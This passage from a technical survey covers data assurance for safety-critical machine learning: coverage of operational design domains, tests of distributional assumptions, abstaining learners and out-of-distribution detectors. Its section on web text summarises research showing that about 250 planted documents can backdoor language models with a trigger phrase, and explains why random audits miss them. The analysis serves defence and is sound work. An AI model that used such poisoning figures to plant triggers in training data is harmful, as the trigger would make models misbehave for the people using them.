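Recordings tend to be far more repetitive than photo collections. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, from the German Aerospace Center, provides an indirect measure of this. It sorts 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters into cells that each span 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of climb rate and one second. Only 6,455 cells contained any rows, which is up to 305 rows per occupied cell on average. The study measured coverage rather than leakage, but if a developer split those rows at random, nearly every test row from a well-filled cell would have close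 neighbours in the training data.

One remedy is to merge near-copies before splitting. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, keep one record per cell and set the cell width from the resolution of the recording equipment. They warn that wider cells can merge states that differ, and narrower ones can let copies through. The other remedy is to split by source, as Dario and colleagues did with runways. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, trained a driving planner on recordings from Singapore and tested it on recordings from Boston. A split by city is a harder test, but a poor result could come from either weak learning or real differences between the cities.

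### Coverage of combinations

Coverage can look complete or poor for the same dataset, depending on what the developer counts. Take four conditions with three values each: weather (clear, rain, fog), light (day, dusk, night), pedestrian (adult, child, wheelchair user) and distance (near, middle, far). There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. These nine samples contain every pair of values:

| Weather | Light | Pedestrian | Distance |
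|---|---|---|---|
| clear | day | adult | near |
| clear | dusk | child | far |
| clear | night | wheelchair user | middle |
| rain | day | child | middle |
| rain | dusk | wheelchair user | near |
| rain | night | adult | far |
| fog | day | wheelchair user | far |
| fog | dusk | adult | middle |
| fog | night | child | near |

There are six ways to choose two conditions and nine pairs of values for each, which makes 54 pairs. Each sample contains six of these pairs, and no pair appears in more than one sample. Coverage is 100% for single values and for pairs, but 72 of the 81 full combinations are missing. The data include a child at dusk, a child in rain, and rain at dusk, but no child at dusk in rain. If the model fails only when all three occur together, these samples will not show it.

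*Coverage-Driven Verification* (August 2026) proposes a two-step assessment to meet EASA's requirements for representative and complete data. The first step tests representativeness, one parameter at a time. The developer chooses a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real operations, otherwise from a reference simulation, a physical assumption or expert judgement. The developer then divides the parameter's range into bins, usually 100, and checks that each bin contains at least one sample. If it does, two measures compare the data with the target. One is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

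D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the target share of bin x and Q(x) is its share in the data. It is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when the data neglect a bin that the target fills. The researchers replace a share of zero with one in a million, so with 100 equal bins a single empty one adds about 0.09. They rate anything under 0.15 as good or better and 0.5 or more as a failure. The other measure, Cramér's V, is less sensitive to empty bins.

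The researchers applied this step to simulations of two neural networks, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn.

| Network | Parameter | Bins filled | Divergence | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | no |
| Vertical | own climb rate | 64.35% | 1.55 | no |
| Vertical | time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 | yes |
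| Horizontal | distance to other aircraft | 100% | 0.02 | yes |
| Horizontal | bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 | no |
| Horizontal | relative heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | no |
| Horizontal | speed of other aircraft | 100% | 0.04 | yes |
| Horizontal | time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 | yes |

Four of the eight pass. The altitude data show why filling bins is not enough. They cover almost the whole range from −2,800 to 2,800 feet, but most lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target is much broader. The data may still be right, because the targets came from expert judgement and the researchers concede that real encounters probably cluster near equal altitude. A failed test shows that the data and the target disagree, and somebody still has to decide which to change.

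They also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance names as an option, but had to abandon it. Its statistic grows with the number of rows, and with 1.97 million rows the test rejected even the vertical network's time to closest approach, which matches its target almost perfectly. Their reported values for Cramér's V need some caution. V is 0.0013 for that same parameter, which by their formula implies a chi-squared statistic of about 3, and that would pass the test easily. The bin check and the divergence give the same four passes without V.

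The second step tests completeness, which is how well the data covers combinations of parameters. *From High-Dimensional Spaces* (April 2026) describes a method in which developers remove combinations that cannot matter, then count how many of the rest have at least one sample. For the vertical network, the researchers started with 55,296,000 combinations and reduced them to 192,000 by keeping the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the network's previous advice. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft were already separating vertically or were too far apart to become dangerous in the time left. An aircraft can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, so with ten seconds to go, it must start within about 633 feet of the other's altitude to come within 100 feet of it. These two removals left 76,416 combinations, of which the data contained 2,001, or 2.62%. Before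 them, the data contained 3.36% of the 192,000 combinations, so more than two thirds of the combinations in the data were ones the researchers considered irrelevant.

The researchers say that the method keeps every safety-relevant combination. That seems right for encounters too distant to become dangerous, because the limit follows from physics. The claim is less convincing for aircraft that are moving apart, since the network might wrongly tell a descending pilot to climb and create a conflict. Most of the reduction came from fixing the other aircraft's climb rate, so even 100% coverage would not support any claim about cases where that aircraft climbs or descends.

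If either step fails, the developer adds data and starts again. Representativeness comes first because correcting a distribution changes which combinations the dataset contains. Adding missing combinations also changes the distributions, so the developer has to check representativeness again. Here the effect would be small, since one new row for each of the 74,415 missing combinations would enlarge the dataset by less than 4%. The two papers use different ranges for altitude and time, and neither reports a dataset that passed both steps.

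A filled cell shows only that the developer tried that combination at least once, so coverage may not predict performance. Braat and colleagues tested whether it does on NuPlan, a collection of driving recordings. They turned each half-second snapshot into a graph of lanes, vehicles and crossings, and searched the graphs for nine patterns such as "approaching an intersection". The Singapore data had 116,838 snapshots on a straight road and 287 on a roundabout, or less than two and a half minutes of roundabout driving.

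They then scored each Boston scene by how often its combination of patterns occurred in the Singapore training data, with a deduction for complexity. The planner tended to make smaller errors on scenes with higher scores, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, so the score accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in error. This is weak support for using coverage counts to predict where a model will fail. The nine patterns may leave out whatever makes a scene hard, and a planner can do well in a rare but simple scene, such as waiting behind a stationary car.

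### Deriving the domain from the data

Coverage needs a list of conditions to count against, and for complex environments experts may be unable to write one. Christensen and colleagues instead derive the ODD from recordings. Each recorded state gets an affinity function, which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state, the method combines the affinities to all N recorded states:

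α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

Two recorded states with affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 give α = 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new state counts as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if α reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using held-out recordings so that the method wrongly excludes at most, say, 10% of similar states. If the developer has examples of states known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby functions until those examples score low.

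Recordings cannot reveal conditions that nobody recorded. Christensen and colleagues tested how much this matters using collision-avoidance networks whose operational design domain (ODD) was already known. They built one domain from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical network and another from 385,925 for the horizontal one, then checked each against a million generated states. Over 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of held-out recordings, it rejected 41% of the generated states inside the vertical ODD and 54% of those inside the horizontal one. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers generated the states. The held-out recordings did not show such a large gap because they came from the same simulations and had missed the same conditions.

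A runtime monitor that rejects valid conditions mostly reduces availability. Accepting unsafe conditions is more dangerous, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD will include such conditions if the recordings contain them. They recommend the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

An ODD derived from training data cannot be used to judge whether those data are complete. The recordings will cover most of it by construction, which makes the completeness claim nearly circular. A check against such an ODD is also a form of novelty detection, because it measures distance from recorded examples, so the safety case no longer has the separate protection of a written ODD.

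Developers can find some conditions missing from the written list by counting the recorded scenes that match nothing on it. In the NuPlan data, 1,618 Boston scenes and 5,457 Singapore scenes matched none of the nine patterns, and one of these scenes seems to show a car park. A coverage table shows which listed conditions are missing from the recordings. Neither method reveals a condition missing from both, so developers also need a source independent of their own fleet, such as accident reports or weather records.

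### Text from the web

Large language models learn from more web text than anyone could read, so developers rely on two automated steps to check it. Filtering removes documents that a rule or a trained classifier recognises as unwanted, such as spam. Deduplication removes exact and near copies, and developers can use the same search to find training documents that contain their test questions. These steps are evidence that the remaining text contains few copies and few documents of the kinds the filter recognises, but they could miss a harmful document that looks ordinary and resembles no other.

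Auditors can also read a random sample, which works well for common faults. If 2% of the documents are garbled, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. If the auditors read m documents and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that less than about 3/m of the dataset is faulty. For 10,000 clean documents, that limit is 0.03%.

Such a limit may guarantee little against poisoning, in which somebody plants documents in the training data to make the model misbehave, often only when a particular trigger phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest model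 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

That model's training text came to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). If ordinary documents were as long as the planted ones, about 1,680 tokens, the text contained about 155 million documents. An audit of 10,000 random documents would then have a 1.6% chance of including at least one of the 250. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to read about 1.9 million documents, which would take one person roughly 15 years of work at a minute each. They would also have to recognise the planted document. A sample of 10,000 with no planted documents is compatible with some 46,000 in the whole corpus. If the number an attacker needs stays near 250 for larger models, which the experiments did not test, a corpus ten times the size would need a sample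 ten times the size.

Ordinary performance tests offer little protection, because a test set of normal text will almost never contain the trigger, and more test data from the same source will not help. In service, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears, and so deliberately breaks the assumption that operation will resemble testing.

The experiments are limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that an operator would soon notice. In a separate test with a different behaviour, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. But Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. There too, success depended mainly on the number of planted examples and hardly on their share of the data. Fine-tuning sets are sometimes small enough for people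 to read in full. For web text, developers can at least record where each document came from, when they collected it and who could have edited it. These records help them investigate if a source later proves untrustworthy.

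## What can be proved about testing assumptions and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Passing every audit in the previous section does not guarantee any limit on how often the model is wrong. For simple models, learning theorists have found tests that do provide a guarantee, because a theorem bounds the model's error if the data pass. They have also proved that some things are impossible for any test or detector.

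### Testing an assumption together with the learner

Many learning algorithms have guarantees that hold only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, often the standard Gaussian, in which each variable independently follows the same bell curve. The usual example is learning a halfspace, a rule that divides the inputs with a flat boundary and answers "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Some labels may be wrong, so the learner only has to come within ε of the error of the best halfspace. With n Gaussian variables, known algorithms take roughly n^(1/ε²) time, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. Without the Gaussian assumption, all known algorithms take time exponential in n.

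Checking the assumption directly is either impossible or takes too many examples to be practical. Total variation distance, the standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. By that measure, no finite number of examples can establish that inputs are close to Gaussian. Even for n yes/no variables, checking that all combinations are equally likely takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, which is about 10^15 for 100 variables.

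Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, got around this by asking for less. Their tester only has to establish that the inputs are close enough to Gaussian for one particular learner to work. The tester and the learner have to meet two conditions together:

- Composability: if the tester accepts data from some distribution with probability at least 1/4, then the learner, given data from that distribution, very probably comes within ε of the best rule in its class. This has to hold for every distribution.
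- Completeness: if the inputs really do follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with probability at least 3/4.

Without completeness, a tester that always refused would qualify. Repeating the test can replace 1/4 and 3/4 with stricter levels.

For halfspaces, the tester compares moments, which are averages of products of the input variables. Under a standard Gaussian, x₁ averages 0, x₁² averages 1, x₁⁴ averages 3 and x₁x₂ averages 0. The tester checks that extreme values are rare, discards the few examples that have them, and averages every product up to some number of factors (the degree). It accepts only if all the averages are very close to the Gaussian ones. Matching these averages is enough because the learner fits a polynomial, and a polynomial's average depends only on moments. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that inputs with matching moments have thin tails and do not cluster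 near any flat boundary. A polynomial can then approximate the halfspace's jump from "no" to "yes" with little average error, because few inputs fall where the approximation is poor.

An ordinary accuracy test can't replace the tester. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the learned rule gets 25% of fresh examples wrong. The inputs may not have been Gaussian, and a far better halfspace may exist, in which case the tester should reject. Or the inputs were Gaussian and the best halfspace gets 24% wrong, in which case it has to accept. The error rate is the same in both cases. (If every label is correct and some halfspace fits perfectly, the problem disappears, and a test on fresh labelled examples is sufficient.)

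The same example shows that the guarantee alone does little to support a safety case. The tester accepts a rule that fails a quarter of the time if no halfspace does better, so a developer still needs the ordinary test to find the absolute error rate. The tester adds evidence that a different halfspace would not have been much safer.

The testing also requires far too much computation to be practical. For ε = 0.1, the halfspace tester's formula gives a degree of about 281,000. Follow-up work reduced the exponent to about 1/ε², but even a degree of 100 with 100 variables requires checking about 9 × 10^58 averages.

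For some classes of rule, such as convex sets (regions that contain the straight line between any two of their points), testing the assumption takes much more time than using it. If the inputs are Gaussian, a learner needs time of about n^√n for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in n. Their proof draws a huge number of points from a Gaussian, then takes every example from those points. A tester that sees only a small part of them cannot distinguish this from a true Gaussian, so it has to accept. In high dimensions, hardly any of the points lies inside the shape that the others span, so for almost any selection of them, some convex set contains exactly those points and none of the others. If the selection is random, the learner has no basis for predicting the label of a point it hasn't seen.

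Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, put the weaker goal in a general form. Choose a class F of yes/no questions about an input. The distance between distributions P and Q is then the largest gap in how often any one question gets a "yes":

dist(P, Q) = max over f in F of |P(f = yes) − Q(f = yes)|

The number of examples needed to check this distance depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of points that the questions in F can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For halfspaces in n variables, the VC dimension is n + 1. If the VC dimension is v, on the order of v/ε² examples are enough. For halfspaces in 100 variables with ε = 0.05, that is about 40,000 times a constant, but the computation may still be slow.

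Coverage audits fit this pattern. If F contains only questions about pairs of conditions, a modest dataset can show that the pairs occur as often as they should, but this doesn't show whether combinations of three do.

### When operation differs from training

Testable learning assumes that training and operation share one distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, dropped that assumption. Their learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled operational inputs, which may come from any distribution. It either rejects the whole batch or outputs a classifier whose error in operation is very probably at most ε. If the operational inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner must output a classifier with high probability. The bound of ε requires that one rule in the class being learned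 labels both the training and operational inputs correctly.

In one method from Klivans and colleagues, the learner trains on a halfspace problem, which locates the true boundary only approximately. The boundaries that are still possible give the same answer for most inputs but different answers for a few. The learner counts how many operational inputs fall in this disagreement region and rejects the batch if there are too many. It correctly accepts a shift that only moves inputs around outside this region. The method works well when the boundary passes through the centre of the data, but otherwise it can need exponentially many examples, so the researchers combine it with a comparison of moments.

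Moment tests are sensitive to rare extreme values. If one input in 10,000 has a value of 10, it adds a million to the average tenth power, which is 945 for a standard Gaussian. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier learners could reject an entire batch over a shift much smaller than ε. Their learner finds polynomials whose average square is much larger in operation than in training, removes the inputs responsible, and accepts batches whose total variation distance from the training distribution is on the order of ε.

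Ideally, the test would also ignore large shifts that do no harm. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that does this for rules made of several halfspaces. It checks whether operational inputs concentrate near the boundary of the trained rule. The test is separate from training and takes much less computation. In principle, a hospital could run such a test on a model trained by its supplier without labelling any of its own records.

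The last two rows of this table come from *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), which has the results closest to deep learning. The other rows come from Klivans and colleagues. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors.

| Model class | Assumed training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, all labels correct | standard Gaussian | n^O(log 1/ε) |
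| Halfspaces, some labels wrong | Gaussian, or uniform over yes/no variables | n^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform over yes/no variables | n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | bounded, with extreme values rare | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| Networks of depth t with k units in the first hidden layer | bounded, with extreme values rare | polynomial in n, times 2^Õ(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε) |

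The result in the fourth row is an advance because the algorithm takes polynomial time and the operational inputs can come from anywhere, although the correct outputs in operation must stay within some bound. The methods in the fifth row are still far from practical for deep networks. For a network of depth 3 with 100 units in its first hidden layer and ε = 0.1, the last factor in the running time is 2^40,000 before counting the hidden terms, and an image model is far deeper and wider than that. This running time is for these particular algorithms and does not rule out a faster method, but nobody has yet offered a developer a certificate of this kind for a deep network.

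Running time is a bigger obstacle than the amount of data needed. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* notes that older bounds give a learner that needs only a reasonable number of examples, but computing the distances in those bounds takes exponential time. *Relatively Smart* (2026), which develops the related idea of certifiers, also describes this literature as mainly about running time.

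The most recent work tests whether a halfspace suits the data in the first place. The tester in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) can answer "accept", "reject" or "tantrum", where a tantrum means that the inputs are not distributed as expected. An "accept" or "reject" must be trustworthy on any distribution. For Gaussian inputs, the tester needs on the order of n^(2/3) labels for inputs it chooses, compared with roughly n for a tester that makes no assumption. A companion paper, *Testable Testing* (2026), defines such testers for other properties.

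Chen and colleagues also found that a small departure from the assumption can greatly increase the number of examples a tester needs. With exactly Gaussian inputs, a tester that only receives random labelled examples needs about √n of them, where n is the number of variables. If the variance may be slightly larger in some directions, it needs at least on the order of n^(2/3). For a million variables, that is 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. They had expected the older testers to work in this case too.

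### Learners that may abstain

All these learners accept or reject a whole batch, but a car or a clinic needs a decision about each input. A selective classifier can abstain on some inputs and answer the rest.

The strictest version is "knows what it knows" learning. Inputs arrive one at a time in any order, and the learner either answers or abstains. When it abstains, it receives the correct label. It may not give wrong answers, and it may abstain only a limited number of times. If one of N candidate rules is correct, the learner can meet these requirements by keeping every rule that fits the labels so far and answering only when they all agree. It is never wrong, and each abstention eliminates at least one rule, so it abstains at most N − 1 times.

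With infinitely many candidate rules, a learner that abstains whenever the answer is open can fail on very simple problems. Suppose a car should brake whenever an obstacle is nearer than some unknown distance, and the learner has seen "brake" at 10 metres and "don't brake" at 50. The answer at 30 metres is open, so the learner has to abstain. Whichever answer it is then given, a smaller gap remains, and it has to abstain again at the midpoint of that gap. This can continue forever. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Perturbations* that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting.

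Alignment researchers use the term inductive ambiguity identification for the problem of getting a system to notice when its training data don't determine the answer for a new input. If everyone in the training images is standing, the rules "detect people" and "detect standing people" both fit, but they give different answers for a wheelchair user. A learner that kept both rules would ask for the correct answer. If the model is very flexible, however, some of the rules that fit the training data will give different answers for almost any new input. If any function counts as a candidate, the learner abstains on everything it hasn't already seen. Abstention is therefore useful only with a limited set of candidates, and the safety case then has to include an argument that the correct rule is among them.

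Goldwasser and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. Abstain on all inputs where the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

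This works because the correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the correct rule would be a classifier of the kind step 2 looks for, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the training distribution.

With m training examples, m test inputs and VC dimension v, the following holds with probability 1 − δ. Rejectron abstains on at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution, and gives wrong answers on at most 2ε* of inputs from the test distribution, where

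ε* = √(8v · ln(2m) / m) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / m

With a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, ε* for halfspaces in 100 variables is 10.8%, and the guarantee allows wrong answers on up to 21.7% of test inputs. To reduce ε* to 1%, the developer would need about 158 million examples of each kind. Results in practice may be much better than this guarantee, but a lower bound in the same paper shows that, for some classes, no learner can improve on the √(v/m) rate.

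The bound on abstentions covers inputs like the training data. On test inputs, the abstention rate can be higher by as much as the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, so if the two don't overlap, the learner may abstain on every test input. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against relying on abstention where the training data leave out a group of people. Commercial software that guesses gender from photographs did badly on darker-skinned faces, and a selective classifier might only replace those errors with refusals. They recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

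Examining inputs as a batch can reveal repetition. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it a thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary alone, so a detector that examines inputs one by one accepts them all, and accuracy on the batch falls sharply. Even without an adversary, lung scans from patients with a new disease may each look normal but form a suspicious cluster. Waiting for a batch delays the alarm, so the method is unsuitable for emergency braking but can still work for a nightly review of scans.

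If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below the order of √η. For η = 1%, √η is 10%. Computation is again a problem, because Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) proved that a weaker subroutine, for problems where only one kind of label can be wrong, is both sufficient and necessary. Even this subroutine's task is believed to be hard for halfspaces. Goel and colleagues gave the first efficient abstaining learners for halfspaces and decision trees, but only for Gaussian or uniform training inputs.

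### Limits on every detector

All the positive results assume that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, which no monitor can check from inputs alone. For example, two worlds could have identical streets but differ in whether riders of electric scooters count as pedestrians. The camera images have the same distribution in both worlds, so any monitor that uses only the images raises an alarm equally often in both, however many images it receives. In the extreme case, where every yes/no label flips, a model with 1% error in one world has 99% error in the other.

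This limit appears in the theorems as a quantity called λ, the smallest sum of training error and operational error that any single rule in the class can achieve. Klivans and colleagues proved that no learner in their setting can guarantee an operational error below the order of λ. If all labels flip, a rule with training error e has operational error 1 − e, so λ is 1 and the guarantee allows any error rate. The learner cannot measure λ because it has no labels from operation.

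Even when the correct answers stay the same, no detector that examines single inputs works against every OOD distribution. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of inputs from the training distribution P, and let Q be the distribution of only those accepted inputs. Q differs from P, so its inputs are OOD by definition, but the detector never flags them. Distributions much further from P can also escape detection. One could consist of any small group of accepted inputs, such as those the model gets wrong, in which case the model would be wrong on every input and the detector would flag none of them.

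For any particular Q, there is a simple bound. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm under Q, and the false positive rate is its probability under P. By the definition of total variation distance, these can differ by at most that distance, so

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance between P and Q

In the earlier example, the share of pedestrians seen at dusk rises from 5% to 40%. If nothing else changes, the distance is 0.35, so a detector with a 5% false positive rate can catch at most 40% of the new inputs, and only by flagging every image taken at dusk. Each of those images is familiar, but they have become more common. A check on a batch could detect this easily, because 20 pedestrians would include about eight at dusk instead of one. Later experiments test alarms of this kind.

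So a guarantee for single inputs has to exclude OOD distributions that overlap with the familiar one, but excluding them is not sufficient. For example, if we randomly split a trillion possible inputs into two halves and call one familiar, the halves don't overlap, but a million familiar examples give a detector almost no evidence about which half a new input belongs to. Detection becomes learnable if the familiar region also has a simple shape, such as an interval on a line. A detector that flags anything outside the range of m random familiar examples catches every input outside the true interval. It flags a new familiar input only if that input is the smallest or largest of the m + 1 values. Every rank is equally likely, so the false positive rate averages 2/(m + 1), which is 0.2% for 999 examples.

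Many detectors instead treat inputs with low probability density as unusual. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that this can fail even when the density is known exactly, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. For a single continuous variable X, let F(x) be the probability that X is at most x, and suppose F is strictly increasing. Replace each x with u = F(x). The probability that the new variable is at most u is then u, so its density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. No information is lost, but every input now has the same density.

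A change of coordinates can also reverse the ranking of inputs by density. Suppose the brightness x of an image lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so dark images are rare. If a program stores z = x⁴ instead of x, the density of z is 1/(2√z), which is higher for darker images.

| Image | x | Density of x | z = x⁴ | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| bright | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6561 | 0.62 |

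With a density threshold of 1, a detector that uses x flags the dark image, and one that uses z flags the bright image. Le Lan and Dinh extend the argument to many variables by transforming them one after another. The argument also applies to detectors that look for "typical" densities instead of high ones. Researchers had already seen the problem in practice. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that the likelihoods from deep generative models could not by themselves identify inputs like the training data. Even a perfect model would not have removed this difficulty, which many people blamed on imperfect models.

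The argument depends on Le Lan and Dinh's principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same result in any continuous, reversible coordinates. An engineer could reasonably object that some coordinates are better than others, and that measuring altitude in feet is not an arbitrary choice. Le Lan and Dinh would partly agree, since they recommend building prior knowledge into the detector explicitly. Low density can therefore be a useful signal, but the choice of coordinates is an assumption that the developer has to defend in the safety case. The developer can avoid this choice by using the ratio of the density of familiar inputs to the density of an alternative, which stays the same in any coordinates because the same correction factor applies to both densities. But the developer then has to specify what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

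### Where a restricted ODD helps

A developer who can narrow the ODD avoids some of these limits. Narrowing it doesn't remove the familiar inputs that make up Q in the proof that every detector can fail, but the developer can still bound the error rate. If only the frequencies of the conditions change, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates for each condition, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For example, if the miss rate is 1% in daylight and 20% at dusk, no mixture of the two has a miss rate above 20%. Excluding dusk from the ODD lowers the bound to 1%, provided that the car can detect when dusk begins. This approach requires enough test data for each condition, but no OOD detector. It doesn't cover a shift within a condition, such as more children among the daylight pedestrians, unless the developer tests that group separately.

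Overlap is a problem at the edge of the ODD, where images just inside and just outside look nearly the same, so no detector can separate them reliably. The developer can compensate by training and testing the model somewhat beyond the edge. For example, if the ODD ends at a certain light level but the model has also performed well in slightly darker conditions, a late alarm does little harm.

An ODD is also easy to check when it consists of ranges for a few measured quantities. Learning those ranges from recordings is riskier, because the 2/(m + 1) result assumes examples drawn at random from the whole familiar region, and recordings rarely meet that assumption. That is why the domain that Christensen and colleagues derived from simulated encounters rejected so many valid states.

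For concept shift, a restriction helps only if the developer can name what might change. For example, the ODD could specify roads where scooter riders do not count as pedestrians. If a new regulation changed that, the car would be outside its ODD, and the operator would learn this from the regulator rather than the camera. If a change is unannounced, such as a disease beginning to look different on scans, the developer needs to label new inputs. If the change affects 5% of inputs, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected input.

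The density result does not affect written limits. A rule that brightness x must be at least 0.2 can be rewritten as a rule that x⁴ must be at least 0.0016, and both accept the same images. The result does apply to any density score used to find unusual images inside the ODD. Which images count as unusual can depend on whether the developer computes density from the raw pixels or from features inside the trained network.

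## How detectors score a single input

No usable guarantee exists for deep networks, so engineers rely on detectors supported mostly by experiments. These detectors measure different things when they score an input, so they miss different unfamiliar inputs.

Most detectors start from a classifier that somebody has already trained. Its layers turn an image x into a list of numbers called features, φ(x). ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 of them. A final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits f₁ … f_K into probabilities:

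p(class i) = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j)

### Scores from the outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed scoring an input by the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class. A low score makes the input suspicious. The method needs only the classifier. However, the score is a poor measure of actual confidence. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 91%. But a detector only needs to rank inputs, and the score still ranked real digits above noise in about 90% of pairs because most digits scored even higher.

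Softmax discards some information that might help. Compare two inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Largest probability | log Σ exp(f_i) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5.02 |
| 2, −2, −3 | 0.976 | 2.02 |

Each logit in the lower row is 3 less than the one above it. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are the same. The last column, known as log-sum-exp, keeps the overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use its negative as their score and call it the energy:

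E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_i)

The detector treats inputs with high energy as unfamiliar. The logarithm of the largest probability equals the largest logit plus E(x). This is 5 − 5.02 in one row and 2 − 2.02 in the other, so the largest probability is the same in both even though their logits differ in overall level. In a real example from the paper, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had largest probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

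Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. It often does, but the usual training loss does not require it. That loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is equally small for both rows of the table. Each network therefore has to be checked to see whether the level of its logits indicates familiarity.

Both scores measure how clearly one known class beats the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is different from measuring whether the input came from the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers are less certain about them, so a detector tends to flag them even though they are typical of the training data. Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. On pictures of striped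 textures, the classifier's confidence was indistinguishable from its confidence on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) uses the whole list of probabilities instead of only the largest. It fits an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random until each point is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual points. Such a detector could flag an image that the classifier scores as equally likely to be a truck or a frog, if the ambiguous images in the familiar data could all be either trucks or cars. It could not separate the two inputs in the table, because their probabilities are identical.

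### Distances between features

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compare features instead of outputs. Their detector needs the labelled training data once, before deployment:

1. Run the training examples through the classifier and average the features for each class c. Call the average μ_c.
2. Subtract each example's class average from its features, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from the remainders of all the classes together.

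At run time, the score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class average:

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a given distance count for less in directions where familiar inputs vary more. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the nearest class average is (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far away in ordinary distance, but they score 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point scores higher because familiar inputs often differ from the average by 2 along the first feature but rarely by that much along the second.

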